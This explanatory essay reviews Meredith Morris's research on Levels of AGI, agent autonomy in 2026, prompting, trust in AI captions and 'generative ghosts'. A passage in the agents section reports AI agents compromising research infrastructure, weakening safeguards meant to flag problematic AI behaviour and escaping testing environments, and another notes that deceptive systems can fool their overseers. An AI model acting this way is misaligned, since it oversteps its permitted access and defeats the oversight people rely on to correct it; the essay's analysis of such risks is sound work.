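Some risks depend more on what a system can do than on the role people give it. Morris and colleagues expect most harm below Expert AGI to come from human actions, including accidental and malicious misuse. Expert AGI systems should make fewer mistakes, but they could replace workers in more and more industries. Extreme risks, including threats to human survival, arise mainly with Exceptional AGI and ASI systems, which might outwit the people in charge of them. Progress could also outpace regulation or diplomacy, and the first country to build an ASI might gain a large military advantage.

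The risks tied to capability levels overlap with those tied to autonomy levels. Job losses appear under both Expert AGI and the role of AI as an Expert, presumably because they require both a capable system and an employer who lets it lead. A capable system could still eliminate jobs in a lesser role, if one worker using it as a consultant can do the work of three.

Google DeepMind has used the performance scale in its safety work. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which focuses on Exceptional AGI and mainly discusses technical defenses against misuse and misalignment. Morris and colleagues cite that paper for the level's new name.

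They also lean toward including tests for dangerous abilities, such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry, in an AGI benchmark, since most of these skills have good uses too, but they call the question controversial. Even if testers work in a sealed environment, a public benchmark could help malicious people train models for these abilities, a problem they leave to further research. Private tests, which Burnell and colleagues recommend for a different reason, would reduce the danger, but outsiders would then have to rely on an auditor.

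Morris and colleagues also suggest that an AGI benchmark include tests for the abilities covered in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so that a result would indicate specific risks and safeguards. The policy, first published at about the same time as the framework, defines levels of risk, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and the safeguards that each requires.

### What interaction research can do for safety

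In "HCI for AGI", Morris argues that the field of human-computer interaction can help people benefit from AI and understand how to reduce its harms. She proposes work on interaction techniques, interfaces and the physical form of devices, and on methods for design, evaluation, benchmarking and data collection. In the abstract of a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, she also asks how to evaluate systems that may have unexpected effects on society.

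The connection with safety is clearest in three problems that Morris and colleagues want interfaces to solve: telling a system what to do, following how it does it and judging the result. In the economic report example, a good interface would let the user specify what counts as an economic effect, show which datasets the agent rejected and link each figure to its source. A study with users can show whether people would notice a bad dataset, which a benchmark that tests the model alone cannot.

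Such research is less useful against a system that deceives its users on purpose. The system's own explanations may be part of the deception, so overseers also need evidence that the system does not control, such as an independent record of its actions.

### Agents in 2026

The prediction that full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI now looks doubtful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines the coding agents that its researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

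| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement could come from stronger models or from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the two. Success also varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

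OpenAI's staff delegate a lot of work to agents despite these failures. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each researcher's agents ran for an average total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and at the busiest time of day, more than two thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once. When a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to detect, it can make sense to hand over a task that the agent will probably fail. The framework's table ties autonomy to capability but has no column for the consequences of failure.

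Other laboratories report more human supervision. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised, which is close to the "AI as an Expert" level. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that people at Google DeepMind still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

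These figures support Morris and colleagues' prediction that uneven abilities would unlock more autonomy for some tasks than for others, since the same laboratories now use AI in several roles at once. But AI already does some of this work without human help, although Legg's forecasts imply that current models have not reached even Competent AGI. Feng and colleagues had found examples of their highest autonomy level by June 2025, including The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from start to finish.

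*Defining AI Agents* nevertheless reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, and the framework's definition is consistent with this. An agent at Autonomy Level 5 must be able to act "in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and know when to consult people. An agent that behaves badly or never asks for help does not qualify, even if it can work alone. Because Morris's Agent must consult people, it is closer to L4 in the other scheme than to L5, where the user can only watch the agent or shut it off.

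Building alignment into the definition of Level 5 causes two problems. The table lists misalignment as a risk of Level 5, although a misaligned system cannot be at that level. More seriously, no level covers a system that people leave unsupervised before they have good reason to trust it.

OpenAI has already had such systems. On July 20, 2026, it shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In October, the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. In November, California sued the company, alleging that its agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents. People had chosen to run these agents, but the agents took the harmful steps themselves.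 If the models were below Expert AGI, this kind of risk appeared earlier than the framework predicted.

It would be better to define the autonomy levels only by what people hand over to a system, and to assess separately whether it can be trusted. A large gap between what people hand over and what the system can be trusted with would then be a warning.

### Are deployers free to choose less autonomy?

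Morris and colleagues expect designers and users to settle on ways of working that balance safety with other considerations. They say little about competition, which can put cautious developers at a disadvantage. In the OpenAI survey of 101 respondents, the median researcher would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. According to The Rundown AI, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, a laboratory that used its models only as consultants would fall behind quickly.

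The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October it reported no significant acceleration of its own progress, which would mean it loses fairly little through restraint. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

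Ordinary companies face a similar temptation. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but much of the gain did not reach the firms' software output because human review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and produced more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A manager could increase output by reducing review, but the extra revisions suggest that reviewers were finding real faults.

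Companies sometimes restrain their own AI development. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 because of security concerns. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for both a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. His call for mandatory rules suggests that he does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

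A rule that applied to every competitor would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body with evidence that it stays within that level, and the body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent was given a new tool or environment. A certificate could guarantee that an agent asks for approval, but not that the user considers each request before approving it. If the user approves everything, an L4 agent operates at very close to L5.

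## Her studies of how people instruct, trust and relate to AI

An agent that asks for approval is safer only if its user understands the request and can spot problems with it. Morris was studying such problems years before she wrote about AGI. She studies how people tell a system what they want, how they decide whether to believe it, and what happens when they grow attached to it.

### Telling a system what one wants

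Most people instruct generative AI by prompting, which usually means typing a request. In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, a 2024 opinion article in Communications of the ACM, Morris calls prompting "a poor user interface" and wants developers to phase it out as quickly as possible. She says it was essentially a tool for engineers to test and debug models before it became the standard way for everyone to use them.

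She first argues that a prompt resembles ordinary language but does not work like it. People in conversation pick up on tone and context, and they ask when something is unclear. A model's output can change a great deal if the user swaps in a synonym or alters the punctuation, changes a human listener would hardly notice. Image generators often responded best to arcane prompts. One of her examples, a prompt for a picture of an electric guitar, joins descriptive fragments with double colons and ends with what look like software settings. Even a purchased prompt may not work as advertised, because the output is partly random and companies keep updating their models.

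Morris would prefer interfaces that let people speak naturally and that ask for clarification when they need it. She also suggests gestures, sketches, direct changes to what is on the screen and, eventually, brain-computer interfaces that need no surgery. But she thinks menus and templates are sometimes better than free expression, because they show beginners what the system can do and an empty text box does not.

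Morris, Cai and colleagues (2023) had already explored some of these options in *The Design Space of Generative Models*, which lists four input formats: free text, a restricted set of choices, a template, and edits to existing work, such as circling the part of an image that came out wrong. They also consider how systems present results. For instance, showing several answers instead of one can change whether users think the system always gives the same response. They recognize that needs differ. An artist may not want an image file to contain the prompt that produced it, but in clip art the prompt could serve as a description for blind readers.

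Morris expected that within a few years people would look back on prompts as "a fad of the early 2020s". In late 2026 people still type most of their requests, though the exact wording seems to matter less. *ChatGPT does not have a user manual. Let's not create one* (2024) describes early steps in this direction. The search tool Perplexity asked users to clarify vague requests, and ChatGPT broke complex tasks into steps without being told to. Coding agents now do hours of work from broad instructions. An undated blog post, *Why prompting should not be our focus when teaching students about AI*, goes further, saying that prompting is no longer a crucial skill. But Electronic Book Review's *The Prompt as Practice* (2026) still places prompting between code and natural language, much as Morris did. These sources offer opinions and examples, which don't establish how sensitive current models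 are to wording.

Her concern about intent has become more pressing with AI agents. Someone who gets a bad picture can try again in seconds, but an agent that misinterprets a vague request may work for hours before anyone notices. Even a model that interprets every sentence correctly lacks whatever the user forgot to mention or has not yet decided. Asking the user questions and showing them unfinished work address that problem better than a clever prompt.

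Morris's second argument is about AI research. In "p-hacking", scientists analyze their data in many ways and report whichever analysis gives a statistically significant result. Morris fears that AI researchers do something similar, often without realizing it, when they try dozens of prompts and publish only the successful ones, which she calls "prompt-hacking".

Trying many wordings of a prompt can make an ineffective technique appear to work. Suppose a technique has no real effect, but each wording has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If a researcher tries 20 wordings and the results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure would usually be lower, because similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, but still well above 5%.

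To counter prompt-hacking, Morris proposes that journals and conferences require authors to report their exact prompts, how they arrived at them and which ones they discarded. Researchers could also repeat important studies and perhaps register their prompts in advance. She gives no estimate of how common prompt-hacking is. Still, this argument has held up better than the first, because researchers can choose which results to publish even when they use a stronger model.

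Prompting also matters for measuring AGI, because two laboratories can run the same benchmark with different prompts and get scores that are not comparable. Burnell and colleagues' plan to report the uncertainty of each score would help, provided the uncertainty includes variation across prompts as well as across repeated runs.

Morris was one of three lead advisors on *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a broader review of how people and AI systems adjust to each other. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) selected 411 papers from an initial pool of 34,213, covering January 2019 to January 2024. They describe two directions of alignment. "Aligning AI to humans" means using people's goals and values to train, steer and customize systems. "Aligning humans to AI" means helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI. They argue that most research treats alignment as a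 fixed target and neglects how people's values change as they use the technology.

The second phrase is unfortunate because it can sound as if people should conform to machines, though including criticism in the definition makes it easier to defend. The two directions can also compete. A course in writing prompts would help people adapt to AI, whereas Morris favors, in her article, having the system do more of the adapting.

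### Knowing when a system is wrong

Blind people usually cannot check computer-generated descriptions of pictures against the originals. Anyone who asks an AI system a question they cannot answer themselves is in a similar position. Morris and three co-authors studied the problem in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, which they presented in 2017 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

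MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues first observed six Twitter users who were blind or could see only a little light. They used a screen reader, which reads text aloud, to go through 14 tweets whose pictures Microsoft's software had captioned. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants about errors and explained that phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think" showed how confident the software was.

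Participants mostly believed the captions anyway. One tweet paired Hillary Clinton's campaign message about proving wrong those who say "our best days are behind us" with a photograph of her walking onto a stage. The caption began with a warning of low confidence and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman had said she trusted captions only 50% and asked her daughter to check pictures before she shared them. Yet she said she would probably have shared this one, and made sense of it by imagining the skateboarder was an older man.

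The team then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people, who each rated captions for ten tweets. Some participants received positive wording, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat". Others received negative wording with the same information: "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". The researchers also compared percentages with verbal expressions of confidence, which made no significant difference. Negative wording did:

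| Average rating | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that did not fit the tweet (3-point scale) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| How much those captions helped in understanding the image (5-point scale) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| How much captions that fit the tweet helped (5-point scale) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

MacLeod and colleagues recommend negative wording because it made people more skeptical of ill-fitting captions without reducing their reliance on plausible ones. But the effects are small, and the statistics probably overstate their certainty because the tests appear to treat about 400 ratings of ill-fitting captions as independent, although each person supplied four. Wording also had no significant effect on trust in the captioning system as a whole.

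A larger problem is that a plausible caption can be wrong. Under a tweet asking for wildlife photographs, the software described two floating otters as a bear swimming. It also mistook basil on a plate of pasta for broccoli. The researchers counted both captions as fitting their tweets, and negative wording made captions in that group seem more helpful. The warning therefore worked mainly when the tweet itself gave people a reason for doubt. The software's confidence scores were also unreliable. It gave a 98% confidence score when it identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse, and a 2% chance of error does not sound alarming however it is worded.

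AI systems have since moved from single-sentence captions to long descriptions, and someone puzzled by the skateboarder could now ask a follow-up question. But the same model would answer it, and might repeat its mistake with more supporting detail. If today's errors are rarer and more plausible, they are more like the otters than the skateboarder, and people will find them harder to catch.

Developers had mostly tested captioning software by asking sighted people to judge it or by comparing its output with captions written by sighted people. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), Guo, Kamar, Morris and others warned that other common AI systems might also fail disabled people or discriminate against them. Speech recognition, for example, may not work for someone whose disability affects their speech. They called for research to find such failures, test for them,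 build suitable datasets and develop better methods.

Morris's *AI and Accessibility* (2019) discusses the difficulties of collecting the data. People with rare disabilities may be easy to identify in a dataset, and data from non-disabled people who simulate a disability can be misleading. *Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (Bragg, Koller and colleagues, 2019), a review that Morris co-wrote after a two-day workshop, found that researchers in different fields were working on separate parts of the problem. It called for Deaf people to take part throughout and for larger, more representative collections of signing videos.

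General-purpose models now do many tasks that separate programs did in 2019, but a high average score can still hide poor results for a small group. The Levels of AGI framework has this weakness because its percentiles compare a system's performance with people's but don't show whom the system serves badly.

Even experts can have trouble checking what AI gives them. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields* (2023), Morris interviewed 20 scientists in January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Their fields ranged from seismology to anthropology, and she excluded people with doctorates in computer science. They hoped AI would help with reviewing literature, cleaning data, writing code and explaining jargon. They worried about cheating, invented facts, fake data and a flood of poor papers. All 20 worked at least part-time for Alphabet, Google's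 parent company, so they may have been unusually open to the technology. A later study, *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025), included operations staff as well as scientists and asked specifically about privacy and security.

Morris's interviewees worried that AI would invent facts, and these errors would also take time to catch. If AI speeds up reading and coding but people still have to check the results, checking could become the bottleneck, as code review did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

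### Forming a relationship with a system

Accuracy may not be the main concern for people who want company or comfort from AI. Morris is one of 57 authors of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report on systems that plan and act for their users. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues say that a relationship with an assistant should benefit the user, preserve their autonomy and not depend on "unwarranted emotional entanglement". They also criticize the usual practice of testing models in isolation, because some harms appear only when people use a system or when it spreads through society.

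Morris examined an extreme case with Jed Brubaker, who studies what happens to people's data after they die. In *Generative Ghosts*, posted in 2024 and presented at CHI in 2025, they discuss AI systems that represent a dead person and can produce new content in character. An older system, Fredbot, could only quote from the writings of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's late father. A generative ghost might comment on events after the person's death and act in the world, for example by earning money.

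Morris and Brubaker describe seven choices for designers:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Provenance | The person creates their own ghost, or someone else does, with or without permission |
| Deployment timeline | The system starts work during the person's life, or only after their death |
| Anthropomorphism | It speaks as the dead person ("reincarnation") or about them ("representation") |
| Multiplicity | There is one ghost, or several for different audiences |
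| Cutoff date | It stays as the person was, or changes over time |
| Embodiment | It is only a chatbot, or has a robot body or an avatar |
| Representee | It represents a human or an animal, such as a pet |

These choices can be painful, for example when parents create a ghost of a dead child. A ghost with a fixed cutoff date stays the same age forever, while one that evolves grows into someone who never existed.

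Ghosts could help a widow learn how her husband used to repair the kitchen faucet, give a great-grandchild advice at a wedding, or let future generations question a representation of a Holocaust survivor. They might also comfort mourners. Many people already talk to the dead at a graveside, and researchers generally consider this a healthy part of grieving. But Morris and Brubaker note that the dead do not reply, and nobody knows whether talking to a ghost that does would have the same effect.

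Morris and Brubaker sort the dangers of ghosts into four groups. The mental health risks include dependence, delayed acceptance of the death and a "second death" if the company running the ghost closes. A ghost could damage someone's reputation by revealing a secret or inventing one. Criminals could steal information from a ghost or hold it for ransom, and an abusive husband could design one to keep tormenting his wife after he dies. Finally, ghosts could change religion, work and family life in ways that are hard to predict. They acknowledge that their account of mental health comes mainly from Western research, and that contact with ancestors is normal in many other cultures.

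As safeguards, they suggest that ghosts should perhaps never start a conversation, and that a system might detect overuse and then reduce the hours it is available or refer the user to a professional. They also want a reliable way to switch off a ghost that someone has hacked or designed to harass people. Monitoring for overuse would protect users' health but reduce their privacy, because software would have to analyze a mourner's most private conversations.

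The paper is conceptual, but Brubaker and other colleagues have since tested one of its dimensions. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 bereaved people chatted with two versions of someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person and the other about them. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its replies.

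Most participants found the first-person version more vivid, and several worried that they or their relatives could come to depend on it. Morris and Brubaker had suggested that such "reincarnations" increase the risk of mistaking a ghost for the real person. But speaking in the third person was a weak safeguard. Several participants still addressed that version as "grandma" or "grandpa", and nobody did the reverse with the first-person version. Participants also cared more about whether the language felt right than whether the facts were correct. One man lost his sense of connection when the simulation of his stepfather used a greeting his stepfather would never have used.

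A single session cannot show whether dependence develops. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used such chatbots for at least a month. Many valued a private place to grieve, and one compared hers to a crutch. Others deliberately limited their involvement. Because Li and Lan recruited people who had kept using the chatbots, they would have missed most people who tried one and quickly stopped. Neither study measured whether users coped better or worse than other mourners.

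The interviews complicate Morris and Brubaker's prediction that an accurate ghost would keep reminding mourners of a person's faults and, they worried, prevent memories from softening. Li and Lan found that users chose what to tell the chatbot, corrected replies that seemed out of character and gradually built an idealized figure. Some began to confuse events the AI had made up with real memories. One man attributed his simulated uncle's memory lapses to old age, much as the woman in the caption study had imagined an older skateboarder. Other users were reminded by obvious mistakes that they were talking to a machine, and more accurate ghosts would provide fewer of these reminders.

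The interviews also suggest that safeguards in specialized products would miss many users. Of the 26 people, 17 used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot, and users typically created their ghosts by supplying memories, personality traits and favorite phrases. Rules for companies that sell ghosts would not cover these users. The developer of a general chatbot could add protections, but it would first have to tell whether a user was mourning someone or trying out a character for a novel.
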